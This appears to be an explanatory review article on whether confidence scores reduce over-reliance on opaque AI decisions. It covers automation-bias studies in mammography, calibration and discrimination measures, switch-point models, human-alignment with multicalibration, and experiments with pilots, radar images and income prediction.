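# Confidence Scores as a Partial Remedy for Over-Trust in Opaque Machine Decisions

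## Over-trust, opaque machines and the confidence score

A confidence score is a number or label that a system attaches to a decision to indicate how likely the decision is to be correct. A program that reads chest X-rays might return "pneumonia, 92%" for one patient and "pneumonia, 55%" for the next. People often accept a machine's decision when they should not. Researchers have proposed confidence scores as a remedy for this over-trust, because a low score gives people a reason to put less weight on a weak decision. The proposal has most appeal for opaque systems, typically neural networks, where users and often even makers cannot follow the steps from input to decision.

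### Following a wrong machine, refusing a right one

Over-reliance means following a machine's decision when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this tendency can persist "even in the face of contradictory information".

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram the radiologists saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system but which the experimenters had supplied. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the supposed system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists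 chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those numbers compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving readers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that these readings did not affect any patient's care. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead experts, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. The weakness is also not limited to advice from machines. The review reports another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert.

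Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% to 39% with AI support. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated on these cases less often. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. The tool marked only regions with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100 and showed no score for the rest. Confidence scores that appear only beside marked regions cannot warn readers about cancers the tool leaves unmarked.

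Under-reliance, the opposite error, means rejecting a machine's decision when it is right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five specialists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists moved toward the AI's figures, but not far enough. They also treated those figures as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray, and so in effect counted some of the evidence twice. By the paper's analysis, giving the AI too little weight would on its own only have shrunk the benefit, whereas double counting can make accurate advice harmful. *Developing,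 Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the habit of rejecting a machine's information "algorithmic aversion".

To tell over-reliance from under-reliance, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided alone. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records one answer before the advice and another after it. Switching from a right answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer after right advice counts as under-reliance. Which error is more common depends on the setting. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help from AI, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time.

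How often people agree with a machine is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. Someone who accepts every suggestion of a very accurate system will usually be right without ever having told good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* about a literature that has mostly measured trust, an attitude, when it needed to measure behaviour. Their search of two databases left 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. General warnings about AI don't solve the problem, because a person who becomes more suspicious of everything the machine produces will avoid some of its errors but also reject some of its correct decisions. To reduce both kinds of mistake, people need to know which decisions to doubt.

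### What opacity takes away

When a procedure is transparent, a user can sometimes see that a particular result is unreliable. A doctor who adds up points on a printed risk chart, for example, can see that one entry rests on a doubtful blood test and discount the total. Users of an opaque system can't inspect the steps behind a result, so they can judge it only by the system's track record.

A track record gives only a machine's average accuracy. A user who knows that a machine is right 80% of the time, and nothing else, can't tell which decisions are the roughly one in five that are wrong. Always following the machine lets every error through, while overriding it on a hunch means rejecting some correct decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) likewise notes that benchmark accuracy gives broad guidance but no information about the reliability of a single prediction. Telling users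 the average can even make matters worse. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) discusses an earlier deception-detection experiment in which an AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Accuracy figures and explanations made participants more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Users often lack even a reliable figure for a system's average accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, before any independent evaluation. Independent researchers later found, across 38,455 hospitalisations, that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Sánchez observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge from them how a system performs across a population. General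 education about AI may not solve this problem. Sánchez also reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the harm.

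### The remedy and where the number comes from

A confidence score would give a separate estimate for each decision, which the average does not. According to Zhang and colleagues, people should in theory rely on the AI when its confidence is high and on their own judgement when it is low. The Radiological Society of North America's press release on the mammography experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), lists displaying confidence levels among the possible safeguards against automation bias. It also lists teaching users about the system's reasoning process, which is hard when nobody can follow that process.

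Engineers have several ways to produce the number, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The most direct source of a confidence score is a classifier's own output. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and many classifiers compute a probability for each category, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The program chooses the category with the highest probability, and that probability serves as the confidence score. This differs from the probability of disease, since a 5% chance of cancer means 95% confidence in the decision "no cancer". Commercial products add to the confusion by using their own scales. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns trainees that a suspicion score of 87 is not an 87% chance of malignancy (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*,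 a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a normal mammogram from the British study on which the AI had marked three regions, two with scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without the AI, and two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, though one image is not enough to establish that.

Engineers can also estimate confidence from disagreement among several models. They train a set of models on different samples of the data, or run one network many times with random parts switched off, and treat a wide spread of outputs as a sign of low confidence. The method works only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Models with similar training can agree on the same mistake, and people find agreement persuasive. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, over-reliance rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

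Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and compute a probability for each possible next token. Token-probability confidence combines the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, for instance by multiplying them. One drawback is that the score applies only to a particular wording of the answer. If a model could equally well write "Paris" or "the city of Paris", the two phrasings split the probability between them, so the score for either one understates the model's confidence in the answer they share.

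Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem. A program asks the model the same question, say, 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers have the same meaning. Seventeen matching answers would give a confidence of 85%. This takes 20 times the computation, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it all 20 times.

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one, which anyone with a chat window can do. The model replies with a figure or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This is stated confidence, which many papers call verbal confidence. But the model generates the reply as text, and it need not match the token probabilities behind the answer.

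### Two ways for a score to be good

Whatever its source, a score can succeed or fail separately on calibration and discrimination. A calibrated machine's reported confidence matches its actual accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the decisions it reports at 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. Li, Steyvers and others call it metacognitive sensitivity.

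The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the machine's decisions into bins by reported confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

```
ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|
```

Here N is the number of decisions and n_b the number in bin b. Zero is perfect.

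For discrimination, the measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Draw one right decision and one wrong decision at random; the AUC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

```
AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)
```

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Li and Steyvers also derive the AUC from a simple model. They assume that confidence, after a transformation that stretches out the ends of the scale, follows a bell curve for right decisions and another of equal width for wrong ones. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76, and two give 0.92. Medical papers usually report a different AUC, which measures how well a program separates sick patients from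 healthy ones. The sepsis model's published AUC of 0.63 is of this second kind, so it doesn't measure how well any confidence score picks out the model's errors.

Three invented machines show how far the two properties can come apart. Each makes 100 decisions and gets 80 right.

| Machine | Reported confidence | Right decisions | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
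| B | 90% on 60, 65% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 99% on 80, 98% on 20 | 80 of 80, 0 of 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Machine A is perfectly calibrated and never reveals which decisions are weak. Its user is exactly where a user with only the overall accuracy would be. Machine B is just as well calibrated and does give a warning, though a rough one, since 26 of the 40 decisions that it flags are right. Machine C separates right from wrong without a single slip, but anyone who takes its figures at face value will see near-certainty everywhere and follow it into all 20 errors. (The ECE for C assumes that 98% and 99% fall in separate bins. With both in one bin it comes to 0.19, a reminder that the measure depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.)

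Engineers can also fix C more easily than A. C needs only recalibration. Methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve from reported confidence to observed accuracy, can turn its 98% into something close to zero. These methods can't fix A, because no curve can separate decisions that all have the same score. Li and Steyvers note that improving discrimination typically requires changing the model's design or training.

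### Why the remedy can only be partial

A confidence score helps only if it is accurate, and users of an opaque system have little way to check. The clinician who could not tell from individual alerts that the sepsis model was failing would also be unable to tell from individual scores that predictions scored at 90% were right only 60% of the time. Tests of machines' reported confidence have given mixed results, so users cannot assume the scores are accurate.

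People must also use the score well. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities but combined them badly with their own judgement. Their diagnoses improved where the AI was highly confident and got worse where it was uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that scores could align people's trust with the machine's confidence without making their decisions more accurate.

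A confidence score also does not show why the machine is uncertain. A figure of 60% might reflect a blurred image, an unusual patient or two diseases that look alike on film, and each would call for a different response. The score reflects only the information the machine received. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI worked from the image alone, without the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results, which improved the radiologists' diagnoses. A doctor who knows that the patient has a high fever cannot tell from "pneumonia, 60%" whether the fever resolves the machine's uncertainty or is irrelevant to it.

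## What a confidence score can do in theory

Suppose a machine decides 100 cases and gets 80 right. On 60 of them it reports 95% confidence, and 57 of those decisions are right. On the other 40 it reports 57.5% confidence, and 23 are right. The machine is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.78. A person who always follows it also gets 80 right. If the person instead follows it only on the 60 high-confidence cases and gets 70% of the other 40 right alone, that makes 28 correct decisions on those 40 instead of the machine's 23, and the total rises to 85.

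The weak cases may be hard for people too. If the person is right on only 55% of them, they make 22 correct decisions there and the total falls to 79. That is one fewer than if they had always followed the machine, even though they used the score as intended. A low score is evidence that the machine is unreliable on a case, but it doesn't show whether the person would do better. The person should take over only if their own accuracy on the weak cases exceeds the machine's 57.5%.

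Researchers use the term complementarity when a person with a machine's help does better than either the person or the machine alone. If the person scores 60 alone and the machine scores 80 alone, a person who reaches 79 with the machine's help has improved but still falls short of complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) lists complementarity among the things the field still has to understand.

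### Cases that are hard for both

People can improve on a machine's weak decisions more often when the two find different cases hard. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared people with image-recognition networks on 4,800 photographs with varying amounts of added visual noise. They estimated how closely the underlying confidence of two classifiers, human or machine, was correlated across images. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. On some images, at least four of the five networks were right but at most one of six people was. On others, all six people were right and confident, while at most one network was correct.

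A correlation of 0.4 suggests that a network's weak cases are harder than average for people, though many are still easy. In other tasks, the overlap could be larger or smaller. A blurred X-ray is hard for both the network and the radiologist, but a doctor who has the patient's history may find a case easy that is ambiguous on film. Where the overlap is large, people can discount the machine's weak decisions and still make as many errors, which may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues saw no improvement in accuracy.

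In the photograph experiment, a statistical model combined the two sets of answers. Pairing a person with a network generally worked better than pairing two people or two networks, except when the network was much weaker than the person. This shows that people and networks can complement each other, but not whether a person can get that benefit by looking at a confidence score.

### The switch-point

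Li and Steyvers worked out how much a person could gain from a confidence score of a given quality. Their model uses the two bell curves described earlier, set a distance d apart, one for the machine's confidence when it is right and one for when it is wrong. The machine's overall accuracy is θ. In the simplest version, the person is right with the same probability, c_h, on every case.

As the machine's confidence rises, so does the probability that its answer is right. Li and Steyvers call the confidence level at which that probability equals the person's accuracy, c_h, the switch-point. The person should follow the machine above the switch-point and decide alone below it, where the person is more likely to be right. In the 100-case example, a person with 70% accuracy has a switch-point between 57.5% and 95%, while a person with 55% accuracy has one below both figures and should never decide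 alone.

A person who follows this rule will be right with probability

```
accuracy = c_h × [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit(c_h) − logit(θ)) / d − d/2
```

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Φ(r) is the share of the machine's right answers that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The square bracket after c_h is therefore the fraction of cases that the person decides, and c_h times that fraction is what the person gets right. The last term counts the machine's right answers that the person leaves alone.

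If a machine is 66% accurate with an AUC of 0.76, and a person is 55% accurate, then d is about 1 and r is about −0.96, so 17% of the machine's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones fall below the switch-point. Out of 100 cases, the person decides about 29 and gets 16 right. The machine gets another 55 right, for a total of 71. If the same machine had an AUC of 0.99, 4% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones would fall below the switch-point. The person would then decide 34 cases and get 19 right, and the machine would get another 63 or 64 right, for a total of 82.

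The formula contains no measure of calibration because Li and Steyvers explicitly assume that the user is an ideal observer. Such a user knows exactly how the machine's reported confidence relates to its accuracy, is well calibrated about their own answers, and combines the two without error. With the badly calibrated machine C described earlier, an ideal user would place the switch-point between its two figures, 98% and 99%, and lose nothing. Real users rarely know how a machine's confidence relates to its accuracy, so calibration matters a good deal for them.

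The formula also assumes that the person is as accurate on the machine's weak cases as on its strong ones. This leaves out the overlap in difficulty that reduced the number of correct decisions from 85 to 79, so the formula is too optimistic where that overlap exists. Li and Steyvers extend the model to people whose own confidence varies from case to case. Such a person has a separate switch-point for each level of their confidence, and the surer they are, the higher the machine's confidence must be before they should defer to it. The general pattern of results stays the same.

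### When a less accurate machine helps more

Li and Steyvers tested the predictions on 110 people recruited online. In each trial, participants watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours and named the most common colour, which always had 150 dots against 100 for each of the others. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, and could then revise. Each participant did 100 trials and saw the correct answer at the end of each one. Each worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and AUC the experimenters had set in advance.

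Participants were right 55% of the time on average before advice. The table compares their accuracy after advice with the accuracy the formula gives for a person who is right 55% of the time without advice.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People before advice | Formula | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
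| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The formula is never off by more than 0.04. Among the four assistants with 66% accuracy, going from the score with the worst discrimination to the one with the best raised people's final accuracy by 11 points, about two-thirds of the 16 points the formula predicts. Two groups did slightly better than predicted. With 21 to 23 people in a group, that could easily be chance, but participants could also beat the formula by keeping the answers they were surest of, which the formula doesn't account for because it treats c_h as fixed.

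Surprisingly, the assistant in the last row raised people's accuracy to 78%, although it was right only 55% of the time, no more often than the people it was helping. Assistants with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.50, 0.76 or 0.89 helped less, and the differences were statistically significant. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario.

Out of 100 cases, the 55% assistant makes 45 errors. By the formula, about 43 of them fall below the switch-point, along with only three of its right answers. The person decides those 46 cases, gets 25 right, and follows the machine on only two of its errors. The 66% assistant with an AUC of 0.76 makes just 34 errors, but about 16 of them score above the switch-point, so the person follows them. The person also takes over 11 cases that the machine had right, and gets nearly half of those wrong. The person does better with the weaker machine because its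 errors are easier to catch and the person can correct over half of them.

A high AUC gives a less accurate machine no advantage if the person can correct almost none of its errors. In Li and Steyvers' calculations for a person who is right 1% of the time, the most accurate machine is always the best one, whatever its AUC. A less accurate machine can therefore be the better choice only if the person is competent and the machine's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. Li and Steyvers found such machines among 102 variants of open language models on a reading-comprehension test. Accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.84, but three Llama models combined low accuracy with a high AUC.

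Several conditions in the experiment favoured the score. Participants received immediate feedback for a hundred rounds, so they could learn how far to trust each level of confidence. Few working doctors or loan officers get comparable feedback. Every animation also had the same numbers of dots, so the assistant's weak cases were probably no harder for people than its strong ones. Li and Steyvers regard their framework as an upper bound on what people can achieve, and participants in the dot task came close to that bound under good conditions.

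### Why calibration is not enough

If users cannot learn a machine's quirks for themselves, calibrating its confidence scores would spare them from having to adjust the figures. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration can still leave users unable to make the best decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether to treat a patient who may or may not benefit. Here the person's confidence and the machine's both refer to the outcome, so the machine's confidence is its probability that the patient will benefit, and low confidence is a reason to say no. They call a person rational if more confidence never makes that person less willing to say yes. For example, a rational doctor who treats when she and the machine are both 70% confident would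 also treat if both were 80% confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the machine is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every rational decision rule does worse than the best rule.

An invented example shows how. The person's confidence is either low or high, the machine reports either 0.4 or 0.6, and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives the actual probability of the outcome for each combination.

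| | Machine reports 0.4 | Machine reports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's confidence low | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Person's confidence high | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The machine is calibrated, because the probabilities in its 0.4 column average 0.4 and those in its 0.6 column average 0.6. The best rule says yes in the cells with 0.6 and 0.9 and no in the other two, and it is right (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 4 = 75% of the time. But no sensible person would think of this rule, because it says yes when both figures are low and changes to no when either one rises. Of the rules that trust higher confidence more, the best says yes only when both figures are high, and it is right 70% of the time.

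The loss in this example is smaller than the gain. The machine alone would be right 60% of the time and the person alone 55%. The sensible rule would be right 70% of the time, ten points better than the machine alone and five points short of the best achievable. The theorem also proves only that such situations exist, not how common they are.

The problem arises because calibration averages over all cases. The machine's 0.6 is accurate across all of them, but among those where the person's confidence is low, the outcome is less likely when the machine reports 0.6 than when it reports 0.4. More data about the same inputs would not necessarily help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the machine reports the exact probability given everything in its input, because the person's confidence also depends on chance and on information the machine lacks. They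 suggest the theorem may explain why Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with deliberately uncalibrated advice.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask whether any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a decision can guarantee that it never does worse than the least accurate party. They conclude that, apart from a few trivial variations, only rules that always defer to the same party meet this modest standard.

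Consider the natural rule of following whoever is more confident. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the probability of disease in 100 patients:

- In 40 patients both report 0.8, and all 40 have the disease.
- In another 40 both report 0.4, and 20 have it.
- In 10 the person reports 0.8 and the machine 0.4, and none has it.
- In the last 10 the machine reports 0.8 and the person 0.4, and again none has it.

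Both are calibrated, since each reports 0.8 for 50 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and 0.4 for another 50, of whom 20 are ill. Each alone would diagnose 70 patients correctly. If the more confident of the two decides each case, all 20 disputed patients are diagnosed as ill, and only 60 of the 100 diagnoses are correct. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 60.

Peng and colleagues identify one exception. If a calibrated party reports a probability of exactly 0 or 1, deferring to it is always safe, because no further information could change a certainty. Deferring to a report of 0.95 is not always safe, because the report may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. They suggest letting one party normally decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Guaranteeing better results than that requires independent judgements, or data on how the two parties' judgements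 relate to each other and to the outcomes. Statistical methods for combining judgements rely on such data, which a person reading a score off a screen usually lacks. The method in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which applies the photograph model to language models, learns the correlation between person and machine from past cases.

### Human-alignment and how to get it

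Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a property that would spare a sensible person from losing out. They call it human-alignment. As the machine's and the person's confidence rise, the outcome must never become less likely. In symbols, with Y = 1 for the outcome, H for the person's confidence and B for the machine's:

```
P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′)   whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′
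```

The four-cell table violates this. Moving from the top left cell to the bottom left raises the person's confidence and leaves the machine's unchanged, yet the probability drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the largest such drop, here 0.4, the maximum alignment error.

When alignment is perfect, at least one of the best possible rules is also a sensible one. Small violations of alignment lead to only small losses. If every correct decision counts as 1 and every wrong one as 0, the loss is at most two and a half times the permitted violation, so a tolerance of 0.02 limits the loss to five percentage points. This bound can be very loose. At a violation of 0.4 it allows a loss of 100 points, but the sensible rule in the four-cell example lost five.

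Engineers can produce alignment with multicalibration, a technique from research on algorithmic fairness that calibrates a machine separately within each of several groups of cases. Here the groups are levels of the person's own confidence. The program records how confident the person is, finds past cases in which the person was equally confident and the machine's raw score was similar, and reports how often the outcome occurred in them. In the four-cell example, when the person's confidence is low, the program would replace a raw score of 0.4 with 0.6 and a raw score of 0.6 with 0.3. When the person's confidence is high, it would replace 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.6 with 0.9. The rule "say yes above 0.5" then selects the right cells and is correct 75% of the time.

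To multicalibrate its score against the person's confidence, a system must collect that confidence before reporting its own, which few current systems do. It also needs enough past cases at every level of the person's confidence, and the number required rises steeply as the allowed error shrinks. A perfectly multicalibrated score already takes the person's confidence into account, so the best thing the person can do is act on it directly. This may be unwelcome, because the machine then does the weighing of the two opinions that the person was supposed to do.

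Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for alignment in existing data from 471 Americans who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and census records with an AI's help. People raised or lowered their confidence in step with the AI's, as the theory assumes. Alignment was close to perfect for the cities, the only task in which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. But there were only four tasks, and closer alignment did not always bring people closer to the AI's performance. The census task had the worst alignment, with a maximum error of about 0.3, yet people there came within a tenth of a point of the AI on the study's measure of performance. On the paintings, where alignment was much better, they scored almost five points below the AI.

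### The card-game study

A proper test has to vary alignment within a single task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, did this with an online card game and 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and rated their confidence that it was red. The game then showed the AI's confidence that the card was red, and the participant could revise their answer. Each confidence value the AI could report was used for two piles, one with a somewhat higher share of red cards and one with a share lower by the same amount, so the AI was perfectly calibrated by design.

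The experimenters varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. For one group of about 100, they slanted the sample towards the AI's figure. If the pile was redder than the figure implied, people in this group tended to see too few red cards, and if it was less red, too many. They were therefore least confident of red in the rounds where the AI's figure understated how red the pile was. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw one slanted away from the AI's figure. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.10 in the third. According to the study's preprint, the first group had the best-calibrated AI despite having the worst alignment, with a calibration error of 0.036 against 0.055 and 0.090 for the other two.

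Participants in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the pile's majority colour when their first guess was not that colour. When their first guess was already the majority colour, they were one or two points less likely to stay with it.

That is a large benefit, but alignment may not account for all of it. Slanting the sample towards the AI's figure also made the cards agree more with the AI, so its figure was less likely to contradict a wrong first guess. A fourth group, which gives a cleaner comparison, saw the same slanted cards as the badly aligned group, but with AI figures that the experimenters had multicalibrated using data from 302 other people. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and the average error by about two thirds. Participants' choices improved by two points after both good and bad first guesses.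 The evidence for improvement was strong after good guesses but weak after bad ones, where the odds in favour of any improvement were only 2.6 to 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer adjustment with more data to help more.

One result of the card game fits poorly with the original theorem, which concerns the best score that a sensible rule can reach. That best score was almost the same in every group, but the groups differed in how close people came to it. Alignment seems to have helped mainly by making a good rule easier to find.

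### Alignment and learning

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how to find a good rule through experience. They measure regret, the total benefit a learner forgoes over T decisions compared with someone who used the best rule from the start.

Without alignment, the learner has to learn what to do separately for each combination of their own confidence and the machine's. The card game has four levels of human confidence and 13 of machine confidence, which makes 52 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H| · |B| · T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and machine levels.

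Under perfect alignment, each level of the person's own confidence has a single threshold, and the best rule is to say yes whenever the machine's confidence exceeds it. The learner has to find four thresholds instead of 52 separate answers. It can keep regret from growing faster than √(|H| · T log T), a bound that no longer depends on how finely the machine reports its confidence.

The thresholds depend on the stakes as well as the probabilities. The 100-case example treated all errors as equally bad, but if missing a disease is four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the best rule is to order the test whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20%. A person who waits for the score to reach 50% will then make worse decisions than the score allows, however good it is.

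Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran learning algorithms on the records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. None of the data were perfectly aligned, but on every task except the census task, an algorithm that looked for thresholds had less regret than one that treated every combination separately. In the census task, the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose, even among people who were equally confident themselves, so a single threshold could not capture the best rule.

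These learners were programs that kept a perfect tally of past cases, and people learning from memory may gain less. The result also holds only if the learner sees the outcome whichever way they decide. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives will later learn whether it was the right choice, but a bank that turns down a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

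## Experiments on whether people discount low-confidence advice

Experimenters have tested whether real users, like the ideal user in the previous section, give low-confidence advice less weight and make better decisions as a result. They typically give two groups of people advice from the same machine and show its confidence scores to only one. Most of the scores in these experiments were broadly reliable. People usually followed the machine more often when its score was high, but their decisions improved in only some of the experiments.

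### Pilots and radar images

One of the clearest benefits of showing a system's confidence comes from a flight simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other fifteen received continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who received the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work.

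Because the first group already knew the system's average reliability, the second group's advantage probably came from the case-by-case information. But the task also let pilots correct their mistakes. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft handling badly and try something else, and may do so sooner if a low confidence score has already raised some doubt. A radiologist who misreads a scan gets no such feedback, so confidence scores may help less in radiology.

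Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for a hidden target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, or gave no advice. These figures exactly matched how often targets were present. With clear images, the students' answers followed the aid's confidence closely. They reported a target on 77% of trials when it showed 75%, 52% when it showed 50%, and 34% when it showed 25%.

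False alarms also rose with the aid's stated confidence. When a clear image contained no target, the students reported one 63% of the time if the aid was 75% confident, compared with 36% of the time without advice. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias, although some increase is reasonable. Someone who couldn't make out anything in an image would do best to report a target whenever the aid was 75% confident, because they would be right three times in four.

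Spain and Bliss also found that the aid's reputation affected students' answers, which is harder to defend because its figures were equally accurate for everyone. They described the aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid gave a figure of 50%, the first group reported a target on 66% of trials and the second on 53%. People can therefore give the same score different weight depending on what they have heard about the machine. The experiment had no group that received advice without a score, so it can't show how much the score itself helped.

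### Predicting incomes

Later experiments have mostly used simpler tasks and recruited participants online. In the first of their two experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each record, they saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice rounds, they made 40 predictions, each time giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and an AI's.

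Zhang and colleagues showed half the participants the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as being right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. Some participants saw the AI's answer before choosing, while others had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it. For some, the AI also lacked an important fact that the participants knew, the person's marital status. These three variations made eight versions of the experiment, with nine participants in each.

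Participants who saw no confidence scores adopted the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw scores adopted it more often as confidence rose, even when they had to delegate the case without seeing the answer. Most of the difference between the groups came from cases where the AI's confidence was above 80%, in which people with scores followed it considerably more. Between 50% and 80% the groups differed little, apart from a hint that people with scores were more cautious below 60%. The scores mainly led people to accept high-confidence advice, and did much less to stop them accepting low-confidence advice, where a machine makes most of its errors.

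Final accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. When the AI was confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed few decisions. When it was unsure, the case tended to be hard for people too. Participants were on average less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, although the gap was smaller where the AI was least confident. By the switch-point rule, a typical participant should have followed the AI throughout, so a low-confidence warning could not have helped.

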